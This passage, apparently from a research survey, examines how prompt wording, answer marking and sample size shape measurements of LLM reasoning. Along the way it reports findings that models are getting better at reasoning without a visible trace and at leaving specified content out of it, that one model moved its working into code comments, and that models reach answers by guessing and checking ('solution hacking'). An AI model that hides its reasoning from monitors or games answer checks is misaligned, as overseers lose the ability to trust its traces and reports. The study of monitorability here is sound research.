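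Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The usual remedy is to measure the baseline again after choosing the problems, but that wouldn't have helped here because Hakim had the models always output the most likely next token. Repeating the standard prompt should therefore produce the same replies, with the same bad luck, whereas the brief prompt could produce different ones.

Selection could explain why the large models improved when told to be brief while the small ones barely changed, a difference that Hakim argues must be due to brevity. The text gives 10 small and 11 large models, but by the stated limits the published list has 19 small and four large ones. If the list is right, one unlucky reply lowers the large models' average by 25 points and the small models' average by about 5. The chosen problems would then be mainly ones on which the large models had been unlucky, so those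 models would have the most to regain. Hakim also picked large models for the second round partly because they showed the effect strongly, and accepts that this makes the result an upper bound.

Luck can't fully explain these results, because the small models kept a clear lead on three of the benchmarks. Some problems may really suit them better. Others may have a wrong answer in the key, which a stronger model is less likely to match.

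For most of the multiple-choice questions, the brief prompt also asked for the letter of the answer, whereas the standard prompt was just the question followed by "Answer:". The marking program counted a reply as wrong if it couldn't find a clear choice of letter, so a large model that explained the right option in words could fail with the standard prompt and pass with the brief one. This would fit the huge gap on ARC-Easy, where the questions are simple enough that a model with 405 billion parameters is unlikely to fail for lack of knowledge. Hakim checked 200 replies and found that the program read 98.5% of them correctly, but a search for problems on which large models fail would collect many of the replies it misread.

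On BoolQ, the standard prompt limited answers to "Yes" or "No", while the brief prompt allowed ten words and required a reason. Hakim suggests that brevity didn't help because reading comprehension needs elaboration. A simpler explanation is that the brief prompt didn't require shorter answers than the standard one.

The direct prompt gives another reason for doubt. It asked for no working, yet it raised the large models to 61.7%, achieving more than four-fifths of the gain from the brief prompt. Almost any working may have been harmful on these problems, but selection and a clearer answer format could equally explain the gain. The median reply was still 57 tokens, so the large models often wrote more than a letter or a number.

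Long replies may well cause some errors, and the experiment gives good reason to test this, but it can't show how large the effect is. Giving the brief prompt to all 1,485 problems would have avoided the selection, and a reworded standard prompt that asked for a letter but set no length limit would have isolated the effect of brevity.

### An empty thinking section

Many reasoning models write their trace in a separate section before the solution, so researchers can also cut down the working by filling in that section themselves. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) filled it with a single sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs then continued from there.

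On two sets of formal proofs, the model did about as well as with its normal thinking and used less than a third of the tokens. On the other sets, which covered competition mathematics and programming, it did worse when given a single attempt.

It caught up when it had many attempts. Ma and colleagues measured this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If c of n recorded attempts at a problem are correct, then:

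pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 3 correct attempts out of 10, pass@1 is 30% and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. At the largest k on each set, up to 64, the model did as well without the thinking section as with it. So the thinking section mostly made a correct answer more likely on any one attempt, and the model could reach many of the same answers without it. Anyone using the model this way still needs a way to tell which of the 64 answers is right.

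Ma and colleagues also compared the two modes under the same token limit. With about 700 tokens on a set of competition problems from 2023, the model scored 51.3% without the thinking section and 28.9% with it. When a reply reached the limit, they forced the model to answer immediately, even if it was still thinking. A tight limit therefore favours the mode that reaches an answer sooner. At around 3,500 tokens, normal thinking was ahead again on a single attempt.

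None of this tests reasoning without working, because the model still wrote out its solution step by step. On the programming problems, emptying the thinking section hardly reduced the number of tokens, which suggests that the reasoning moved into the reply.

When Claude Opus 4.5 had its thinking switched off but a Python tool available, it did its working in code comments on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It repeatedly wrote code that contained long comments and printed something trivial. Its score fell only slightly. An experimenter who wants to remove the working therefore has to check every place where the model can write.

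### Calculation with nothing written

A stricter test requires the model to write its answer first, for instance by starting its reply with "Answer:" and letting it complete the rest. The way reasoning models ordinarily respond is a poor guide to how well they would do on this test. Hagendorff (2025) points out that reinforcement learning encourages them to spread small steps over many tokens instead of making large leaps internally, so a model may write out steps that it could have skipped.

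Claude Opus 4.5 solves about 45% of a set of 907 fairly easy competition problems when it must answer immediately, and about 91% when it can use up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Most of the problems in the set come from American middle-school contests, and most of the rest come from Hungarian high-school contests.

Some of those answers could come from memory, but the model's success on the 907 problems falls steadily as the difficulty rises, as it should if the model is working them out. On better-known competitions, the same model scores 80–90% without working and does about as well on hard problems as on easy ones, a strong sign that it has seen the answers.

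Written steps could help because they store intermediate results and because they give the model more passes through its layers before it answers. Meaningless text provides the extra passes without the stored results. When the numbers from 1 to 300 follow the problem, Opus 4.5's score rises from 45% to 51%, which is about 50 more problems solved. A row of dots or a passage of dummy Latin has much the same effect, as does repeating the problem five times. The extra text probably isn't acting as encouragement, since changing how the prompt describes it makes almost no difference.

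The gain is small compared with the rise to 91%. Extra text lets the model do more calculations in parallel, but not a longer sequence of them, because the model never reads its own results back in. On these problems, writing down a result and building on it seems to matter far more.

In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while earlier models could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes.

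The time a person spends on a problem is only a rough measure of how much calculation it needs, though. A student may spend most of the 40 minutes looking for an approach that a model might recognise at once. Long multiplication needs no ideas but takes many steps in a row, and even frontier models have failed at five-digit multiplications without working. A model could therefore be very good at problems where the main difficulty is finding an approach, and still need to write out the steps of a long multiplication.

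Better text prediction and changes in architecture seem to be increasing what models can do internally. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that reasoning without a trace improves as the base model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls. It also found that some architectural changes help. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) compiles further evidence of the link with perplexity and cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs text through the same layers more than once and so can take more steps in a row before each token. If the report is right, the limit on these internal steps, which made written steps so valuable in 2022, is looser for this model, though it still exists.

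A short reply or a missing reasoning trace is therefore weak evidence that a model avoided calculation. This includes the shorter replies that one model gave under the no-computation instruction in physics. A model that can solve hard competition problems without writing out its work might solve the resistor grid's five equations internally and then present only two sentences about a reflection.

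## Whether models keep to the method they are told to use

An instruction not to calculate tests reasoning from principles only if the model follows it. A reasoning model may calculate in its trace even when its reply shows no calculation. In experiments, open models from 2025 followed instructions about their reasoning far more often in the reply than in the trace. When the prompt doesn't specify a method, even strong models from 2026 often guess or search for the answers to science questions that were meant to test derivation.

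### Compliance in traces and replies

Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, paired 300 questions with instructions that a program can check. The questions ranged from school science and word problems to AIME and GPQA. Each came with one of six instructions about how to write the reasoning:

- use only a named language
- stay under a word limit
- end with a set disclaimer
- use JSON, a structured data format
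- write only in capital letters
- use no commas

The study tested six open reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. It excluded closed models because their traces were unavailable. In one condition, the instruction applied to the trace. In the other, it applied to reasoning that the model had to set out in its reply. On average, 15.6% of traces and 57.3% of replies complied. Qwen3-235B had the highest compliance rate in replies, 78.7%, but only 25.0% of its traces complied.

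Some of the compliance in traces was probably accidental. Of the 52 language instructions, 14 asked for English, which the models would mostly have used anyway. About 20% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces would meet the word limit even without the instruction. A model that wrote traces of similar length and ignored every instruction would therefore score about 8%. No model ever followed the instructions about JSON or capital letters in its trace. However, R1 used the requested language every time, so it can follow at least one kind of instruction in its trace.

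A single comma anywhere in a long trace was enough to fail it, but most failures probably happened early. In *The First Few Tokens Matter*, Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) looked at four similar instructions, including one to use capital letters, and found that about 98% of the failed traces broke the rule at the first token. Two of their models began almost every trace with "Okay", whatever the instruction.

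### Harder problems and a reworded prompt

Kwon and colleagues also report that models complied less often in their traces when problems were harder. Across the five question sets, accuracy correlated positively with compliance for each of the six models, with an average correlation of 0.78.

The trend is plausible, but each correlation is calculated from only five points. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, and only two of the six do. Longer traces also give a model more chances to break a rule. After an adjustment for length, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.34 for Qwen3-235B and from 0.39 to 0.10 for R1. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all received the same pairs of questions and instructions. If one question set happened to include more of the easy language instructions, every model would look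 more compliant on it.

A model might also fail because it doesn't know which text counts as its "reasoning". Kwon and colleagues tested this on three models by adding to the prompt that the reasoning must go between the markers that open and close the trace. Compliance didn't change significantly. They conclude that models are largely insensitive to the wording, a broad conclusion to draw from one alternative prompt.

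### Second attempts and training

Telling a model that its trace had broken the instruction and asking it to try again raised compliance by an average of 16.6 percentage points, but no model reached 45%. The gain was largest for the word limit. Kwon and colleagues point out that models often write less on a second attempt anyway, so part of the gain may not reflect better compliance.

Training GPT-OSS-20B on 238 examples with reasoning traces rewritten to follow the instructions raised compliance from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. With 715 more examples, compliance reached 44%, but accuracy dropped to 68%.

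A later method worked much better, raising Qwen3-32B's compliance on ReasonIF from 13% to 97%. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) located the first place where a reasoning trace broke the instruction, replaced a token or two there and let the model continue. They then trained the model only on the replacements. The low compliance rates of 2025 therefore seem to be due more to training than to any fixed limit.

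The skill carried over only partly to kinds of instruction that the training didn't cover. Compliance with those instructions rose from 2% to 34% for the version that scored 97%, and to 68% for another version. Accuracy on the ReasonIF questions hardly changed, but Yakovleva and colleagues measured it without the instructions, so this result doesn't show whether a model loses accuracy when it complies.

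### From form to method

Most of the ReasonIF instructions concern the form of the reasoning, so applying the results to "do not calculate" is an inference. A ban on calculation could be harder to follow than an instruction to write in capital letters, because the model may need to calculate. However, models told to avoid arithmetic shortcuts avoided them in nearly all their written working on four-digit problems, so they can follow an instruction about method when it applies to visible text.

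Van Deventer and colleagues measured how well twelve models followed eight instructions about their reasoning traces. Models that were good at adding something, such as a number before each sentence, also tended to be good at changing the style (the average correlation among these six tasks was 0.61). The other two tasks required leaving something out, and models that were good at one tended to be good at the other (a correlation of 0.74). But models that were better at the first six tasks tended to be slightly worse at these two (an average correlation of −0.29).

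A ban on calculation tells a model to leave something out, so how well the model follows instructions to use a particular language or capital letters may be a poor guide to how it will respond. Even the two omission tasks are only loosely comparable, because they required the model to avoid a particular word or the first person, and a model can work out an integral without using the word "integral".

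Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, trained models on instructions to use deduction, induction or elimination. They made the training examples by having a model rewrite finished reasoning traces to fit the instructions. This may teach a model to present an argument as a deduction without teaching it to find the answer by deduction. Their tests used other kinds of instruction, so the results don't show whether the trained models find answers by the method they are told to use.

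Compliance in the reasoning trace and in the reply can move in opposite directions. On mathematics problems, one round of training raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's compliance in traces from 37% to 62% but lowered it in replies from 60% to 37%. Using separately trained settings for the trace and the reply avoided this trade-off.

Models are gaining control over what appears in their reasoning traces. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase this control. According to 凤凰网科技, the December 2026 report from AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. A no-computation instruction may therefore become more effective at removing calculation from the trace, but not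 necessarily from the model's internal work.

### Right answers without the expected derivation

Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, use the term "solution hacking" for cases where a model reaches the correct answer but, at an essential step, replaces the reasoning the question was meant to test with a method that experts wouldn't accept for that question. They describe five classes of substitute method. The table shows what percentage of the flagged solutions in each subject fell into each class.

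| Substitute method | What the model does | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Closes in on a value by repeated calculation | 9.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Enumeration | Tries candidates, sometimes stopping at the first that fits | 7.2 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Pattern guessing | Extends a pattern from a few cases without proof | 8.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Formula guessing | Assumes a formula, then fits or checks it | 44.0 | 65.5 | 18.8 |
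| Answer guessing | Proposes an answer and checks only that it fits | 24.7 | 11.5 | 60.1 |
| Other | For example, solves a simpler problem | 6.7 | 18.7 | 14.5 |

These shares are rough, because in an earlier check an automatic judge and an expert agreed on the class of only 48% of the solutions that both had flagged.

Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions from eleven models to problems from science and mathematics competitions and from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions written by experts. The prompt asked for a step-by-step solution with full reasoning but didn't rule out any method. A panel of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged each solution by majority vote. The judges didn't see the reference answer, and no model judged its own solutions.

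The panel flagged 33.2% of the solutions, including some with wrong answers, although the definition covers only correct ones. The rate was 2.2% on easy textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on HLE. Weaker models attempted only the harder problems, which exaggerates the rise. For the strongest version of each model family, the three rates were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

The kind of answer a problem requires may matter as well as its difficulty. The rate was 42% on HLE mathematics but 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics set. Ren and colleagues suggest that a whole number is easier to guess and check than a formula.

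### Corrected scores

The next table covers the competition and HLE problems. The corrected score counts only answers that were correct and not flagged.

| Model | Accuracy, % | Correct answers flagged, % | Corrected score, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7 | 23.9 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6 | 17.8 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
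| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 19.5 | 30.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 11.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

The correction moves GPT-5.5 from first place to third and Gemini from fifth to second. But the gaps between the top models are small given that there were about 320 solutions per model, and the voting rule favoured Gemini because it was one of the three judges. Judges didn't vote on their own solutions, so both of the other judges had to flag them, whereas solutions from other models needed only two votes out of three.

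Ren and colleagues say that the share of correct answers flagged rises steeply as models get weaker, but this is mainly true of the two weakest models. GPT-4.1's share of 44.1% is probably only 15 of 34 correct answers. GPT-5.2 was less than half as accurate as GPT-5.5, yet a slightly smaller share of its correct answers was flagged.

To test the panel, specialists with PhDs labelled 300 solutions, one specialist per solution. The panel agreed with them 75% of the time overall but only 65% in chemistry. It missed 39% of the solutions that the specialists flagged and wrongly flagged 17% of the others. Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds.

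That doesn't follow for every model, because the unflagged solutions are the larger group. With those error rates, the panel would overcount whenever the true rate was below about 30%, and seven of the eleven models have measured rates below that. False alarms may be rarer in ordinary use, since the experts' sample deliberately included many suspicious solutions. It is safer to conclude that the problem is real but the measured rates could be too high or too low.

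Ren and colleagues suspect that training which rewards correct answers encourages guessing, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a derivation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) similarly argues that rewarding the answer doesn't ensure that the trace validly derives it. Newer models don't always guess more, though. On a shared set of problems, the flagged rate fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. It also fell from 50.3% to 20.4% between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, then rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8.

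### Six primes, a rope and a salt

One of the flagged solutions looks sound. The problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number, N. The model found that the sixth root of N is about 200,162.3, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied sets of primes until one gave N. The six primes are 200,131, 200,153, 200,159, 200,171, 200,177 and 200,183.

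Ren and colleagues call this a numerical search in place of a number-theoretic derivation, and object that it verifies only that the primes have the right product. That check is enough to prove the answer, because a whole number has only one factorisation into primes. It also makes sense to search near the sixth root, because the smallest prime must be below it and the largest above it. If the model really did the tests and the multiplication, its answer is fully justified.

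A physics example is harder to judge. The question asks for the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero. The model recalled that the shape is a parabola and added a two-line justification, which Ren and colleagues dismiss as filled in afterwards. Yet two lines can be enough. Let M be the rope's mass, k its stiffness and g the acceleration due to gravity, and let n be the fraction of the mass between one end and a given point. The tension is k times the rate at which position changes with n, so balancing the forces gives:

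- horizontally: k x″(n) = 0
- vertically: k y″(n) = Mg

So x is linear in n and y is quadratic in n, which makes the curve a parabola. If the model's two lines contained this argument, it wouldn't matter that the model had recalled the answer first.

The model's reasoning is much more clearly at fault in a chemistry example. Asked to identify a thallium salt, the model recalled thallium sulfate, which was the right answer, and checked that thallium makes up 81% of its mass. But it didn't check the carbonate (87%) or the nitrate (77%), so it gave no reason to reject them.

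### When a search is a fault

Numerical search is a legitimate part of science. An engineer may reasonably use Newton's method to find the root of an equation, and mathematicians often find a pattern before they can prove it. The plain prompt also didn't ask for a particular method, so a model that searched broke no instruction. If a question is meant to test derivation, its author can say so or choose an answer that is hard to find by search.

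The argument for treating such solutions as faults is that people use these scores as evidence that models can derive results. Guessing and checking works on a test because the test provides something easy to check against, which a research problem may not. A formula guessed from three cases may also fail on the fourth.

Ren and colleagues accept much of the defence. They allow exhaustive searches, numerical checks of derived results and standard theorems, and they advise against auditing subjects where recall is the intended method. But their definition depends on what each question was meant to test, which may not be stated in the question. They also had only one expert per solution, so they couldn't measure how often experts would agree.

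The label combines two judgements that it would help to separate, whether the solution establishes its answer and whether it uses the expected method. The prime search establishes its answer but may not use the expected method. The thallium solution does not establish its answer, which is a fault even if the prompt allows any method.

### Telling models to derive the answer

Ren and colleagues also tested four prompts that asked for a derivation. One banned the substitute methods by name. Another required proof that the answer was the only possible one. A third allowed an exhaustive search if that was the intended method. The last required the model to choose a method before solving and then mark each key step as derived or guessed. All four told the model to say so if it couldn't solve the problem rigorously.

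The table gives percentages of 1,008 solutions per prompt from the three models on the panel.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Flagged | Correct and not flagged | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 41.5 | 22.3 | 34.7 | 0.0 |
| Named bans | 38.3 | 10.5 | 34.8 | 13.2 |
| Proof required | 37.6 | 9.6 | 34.1 | 16.5 |
| Exhaustive search allowed | 39.8 | 12.6 | 35.1 | 13.1 |
| Method chosen first | 33.3 | 6.9 | 31.3 | 22.5 |

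The first three instructions roughly halved the flagged rate without much effect on the number of acceptable solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that most of the lost accuracy had come from guesses, because models able to derive those answers should have produced more acceptable solutions when told to. This is reasonable, but the total can also stay flat when gains in some subjects offset losses in others. The named bans raised the share of acceptable solutions from 31.1% to 37.2% in chemistry but lowered it from 26.7% to 22.3% in physics.

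The strictest prompt, which made models choose their method first, also lowered Claude Opus 4.7's share of acceptable solutions from 41.2% to 33.0%. Claude gave up on 23.5% of the problems under this prompt. Gemini's share of acceptable solutions hardly changed.

The prompt with the instruction to derive also offered the option of giving up, which the plain prompt didn't. Some guesses may therefore have disappeared only because the model was allowed not to answer. Adding that option to the plain prompt would separate the two effects.

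The panel also judged only the written solutions, so a model could have kept its guesses in a hidden trace, as with the ban on brute force in puzzles. Ren and colleagues let models give up partly to make this less likely, but only an audit of the traces could show how often it happened.

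## How to test reasoning fairly when prompts change the result

A prompt can let a model find its own method, give it one, or restrict the methods it may use. These prompts test different abilities, so an evaluator has to decide what to measure before choosing one. Even then, the result depends on the prompt's exact wording, how the answers are marked and the number of problems.

### What each prompt measures

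| Prompt | What it tests | What else affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Whether the model solves the problem with no help | Brute force may work as well as a shortcut |
| Method hint | Whether the model can use an idea once it has it | The hint may be too vague, or the model may already have had the idea |
| No-computation instruction | Whether the model can reach the answer without heavy calculation | The model may calculate anyway |

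To measure spontaneous use of a shortcut, the evaluator also has to label the methods.

A single score can't represent all three abilities. On the *PhySense* physics problems, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 looked equal with the zero-shot prompt, but GPT-4.1 was about 6 points ahead with the hint. If that gap is real, GPT-4.1 could use ideas from the hint that it hadn't produced unaided. That matters to a tutor who plans to give hints, but not to someone who will just paste in a problem. An average over the three prompts would put GPT-4.1 less than 3 points ahead, which overstates the gap without a hint and understates the gap with one.

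### A fixed prompt, the best prompt or an average

After choosing a type of prompt, the evaluator still has to choose its wording. Most benchmarks use the same wording for every model. This takes little work, is easy to repeat and gives no model special treatment, but the wording may happen to suit one model better than another.

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the format of prompts, such as a label's capitalization or the punctuation after it. Across 53 classification tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points. The largest gap was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. Formats that suited one model often didn't suit another. When one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least 2 points in one format, it had a 14% chance of trailing by at least 2 points in a different one.

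Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, found a more extreme case when they asked models to write a word without a given letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in one version of the instruction raised Flan-T5-XL's accuracy from 19% to 81% and lowered that of its smaller relative, Flan-T5-large, from 54% to 12%. The percentages fit a test of only 26 questions, one per letter, which would mean that Flan-T5-XL went from 5 right answers to 21 and Flan-T5-large from 14 to 3. A benchmark could reasonably use either wording, but Flan-T5-large is far ahead with "excludes" and Flan-T5-XL is far ahead with "lacks".

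Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right score depends on its purpose. A developer who is building a product can choose the best prompt for each model, so the best score is the relevant one. The average over many paraphrases suits a company releasing a model to users who will all phrase their requests differently. For a product with many uses, they combine the two:

combined score = best × (1 − (best − average))

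On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 0.74 with its best prompt but averaged 0.17 across prompts, which gives a combined score of 0.32. A steadier model with a best score of 0.60 and an average of 0.55 would get 0.57.

The best score from many prompts tends to overstate a model's accuracy because it is partly luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% with each of 200 wordings, and each wording is tested on 100 problems. If the errors are independent, the luckiest wording will score about 64%. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise checking the chosen prompt on new problems. A company that tries 200 wordings also has an advantage over one that tries five. In tests of reasoning, a search that allows any added text may also settle on a prompt that reveals the method, and the score would then no longer show whether the model can find the method itself.

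An average across wordings is less affected by luck, but it depends on which wordings are included, and clumsy paraphrases that nobody would use can lower it. Averaging also makes sense only if all the wordings ask for the same thing, so it suits several paraphrases of a zero-shot prompt but not a mix of a zero-shot prompt and a hint.

The best default for measuring reasoning is probably to average scores over a few sensible wordings of each type of prompt. Sclar and colleagues advise reporting a range, and giving the highest and lowest scores beside the average would show readers how much the wording mattered.

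### Sensitivity that comes from the marking

Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how evaluators score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when a program chose the answer option the model gave the highest probability. When a second model compared Gemma's written answers with the answer key, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

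Hua and colleagues report a remaining range of 17 points, but twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't span more than about 2.5 points. The figure should probably be 1.7.

Their results are less reassuring for hard questions. On GPQA, the average correlation between the rankings that different templates produced rose from 0.15 with the program to only 0.50 with the model judge for the same four small open models. The correlation with the judge was 0.90 across all seven models, but the other three are much stronger, which makes a ranking more stable however the answers are marked.

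Mathematical answers can be marked without using a model as judge. On MATH, a program that recognised equivalent expressions produced rankings as stable as the judge's, with correlations of about 0.96 for both. A marking program that accepts √6P/18 for P/(3√6) would remove one source of false differences between prompts.

A model's total score can stay stable across prompts even when its results on many individual problems change. Human annotators checked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 MATH questions under all 12 templates. For 34 questions, the answers were all correct or all incorrect. For the other 16, some templates led to correct answers and others to incorrect ones, but such changes largely cancel out in the total.

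The templates varied the wording and format without adding hints or bans. The study is therefore evidence that rewording alone has a small effect on total scores when the marking is good, but it did not test the effect of supplying a method.

### Consistency across close variants

An evaluator may also want to test whether a model solves a problem every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, did this with 544 easy questions in groups of four close variants. The variants change the wording, objects or layout, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The five best models got 96–98% of the questions right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated runs and variants.

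Some of that drop comes from small error rates compounding, since 0.97⁴ is about 89%. The questions are also harder for models than ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from visual perception, so the scores are a poor measure of ability in mathematics or physics.

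The method would still be useful there. A model might solve the resistor grid because it has seen a similar picture, then fail when the grid is rotated or the nodes are relabeled. Solving every variant would be better evidence that the model looks for symmetry. But under this stricter score, a single arithmetic slip fails the whole group, so the ordinary average should be reported too.

### Comparing models with people

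People and models can get the same question under very different conditions. A physics student has usually practised similar problems and knows which chapters an exam covers, and both work like a method hint. An exam that allows three minutes per question and no calculator works like a no-computation instruction, since hardly anyone could solve 22 equations in that time. A model given only the question and room for 20,000 tokens has neither the hint nor the limit on calculation.

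To deal with this problem, Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. For example, babies stare longer at objects that float without support, which suggests that they know something about gravity even though they may seem not to when they drop a toy.

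Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer, mostly with examples from image recognition:

- **Give machines human limits.** For reasoning tests, this could mean a cap on tokens or no access to code.
- **Give people machine limits.** An image program once labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle". People who had to choose from the program's own list of labels agreed with its choices more often than chance would predict. In a reasoning test, people could get only the model's prompt, with no practice and no chance to ask questions.
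- **Adapt the task to each.** People might need a practice problem to understand what the test wants, while a model might need a precise answer format.

These adjustments can also confirm that a difference is real. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees lacked only the vocal tract for speech taught one of them sign language. He learned some words but never the grammar, which made a deeper difference more likely. Similarly, suppose a model still fails the honeycomb problem with a generous token limit, lenient marking and a prompt that names the half-turn and the change of sign. It would then be reasonable to conclude that the model can't reliably use that symmetry.

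Human performance needs to be measured too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging machines against an inflated idea of human ability. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025), people agreed with the official answers to nine benchmarks only 69.7% of the time on average, partly because some of those answers were doubtful. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) notes that human results can depend on the participants chosen, their motivation, the time limit and the interface.

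Repeated runs of a model aren't a substitute for a group of people. As *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) explains, people differ mainly in background knowledge, habits, tiredness and strategy, whereas a model's answers vary with random sampling and the wording of the prompt. Running one model 100 times is more like testing one student 100 times, with their memory wiped after each test, than testing a class.

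### How many problems a comparison needs

A comparison of two prompts should use the same problems for both and analyse the results problem by problem. Problems with the same outcome under both prompts don't help to show which prompt is better. Suppose that, out of n problems, the model solves b only with the hint and c only without it. The estimated effect of the hint is (b − c)/n. If d is the share of problems whose outcome changed, (b + c)/n, then:

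standard error ≈ √(d/n)

McNemar's test compares results with and without a hint using only the problems whose outcome changes. If 20% of 380 problems change, that is 76 problems, and the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(0.20/380), or about 2.3 points. If the model solves 45 of the 76 only with the hint and 31 only without it, accuracy is 3.7 points higher with the hint. That is only 1.6 standard errors and could easily be luck.

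For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% threshold, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. The threshold itself accounts for 1.96, and the other 0.84 allows for bad luck. With 380 problems, the smallest effect that meets this standard is 6.4 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) works through a similar case in which 35 of 200 answers changed, and arrives at 8.3 points. Detecting a 3-point effect takes many more problems:

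n ≈ 2.8² × d / effect² = 7.85 × 0.20 / 0.03² ≈ 1,740

Comparing only the two totals, as if they came from separate sets of problems, would take many more problems, about 4,000 per prompt for scores near 35%. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found a similar difference in 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, where the unpaired test needed a median of 2.15 times as many problems as the paired test.

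The formula is an approximation that works badly when few problems change. If only ten change, and they split 8 to 2, an exact calculation shows that a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 11% of the time.

### Repeated runs

The outcome on some problems changes only because the model's replies vary from run to run. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of problems, and finds that the noise between runs is usually larger in paired comparisons. Averaging over more runs reduces only the noise between runs.

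An evaluator can measure it by running the plain prompt twice. Suppose the two plain runs disagree on 15% of problems, while a plain run and a hinted run disagree on 20%. If the hinted replies are about as variable as the plain ones, then 15 of those 20 points are random variation, and the other 5 reflect problems on which the hint changed the chance of success. With k runs per prompt, the calculation uses this in place of d:

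0.05 + 0.15/k

With eight runs, it comes to about 0.069, and 600 problems are enough to detect a 3-point effect. That takes 9,600 replies, compared with about 3,500 for a single run of each prompt on 1,740 problems. Repeated runs therefore make sense when problems are hard to write and replies are easy to generate. Even with unlimited runs, the test would still need about 440 problems.

Miller (2024) gives a similar example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. With 198 questions, doing ten runs instead of one reduces the smallest detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, more runs could not reduce it below 6.6. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that pairing and averaging together reduce the difference needed for significance from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

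Miller advises against reducing the noise by lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. At the lowest setting, a model that would choose the right option 60% of the time always chooses it, and one that would choose it 40% of the time never does. This stops the replies from varying, but it also changes what the test measures and may make the result depend even more on which problems are included.

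### Related problems and many comparisons

The sample sizes so far assume that the problems are independent. Problems based on the same principle may respond to a hint in the same way, so 20 of them provide less information than 20 unrelated ones. For equal groups of m problems, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r), where r is the correlation within a group. In groups of 20, a correlation of 0.1 raises the standard error from 2.3 points to 3.9. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage.

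When test items are related, one way to estimate the error is to resample them in whole groups. Paraphrases need to be grouped too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples each question together with all its paraphrases, since ten wordings of one problem don't count as ten problems.

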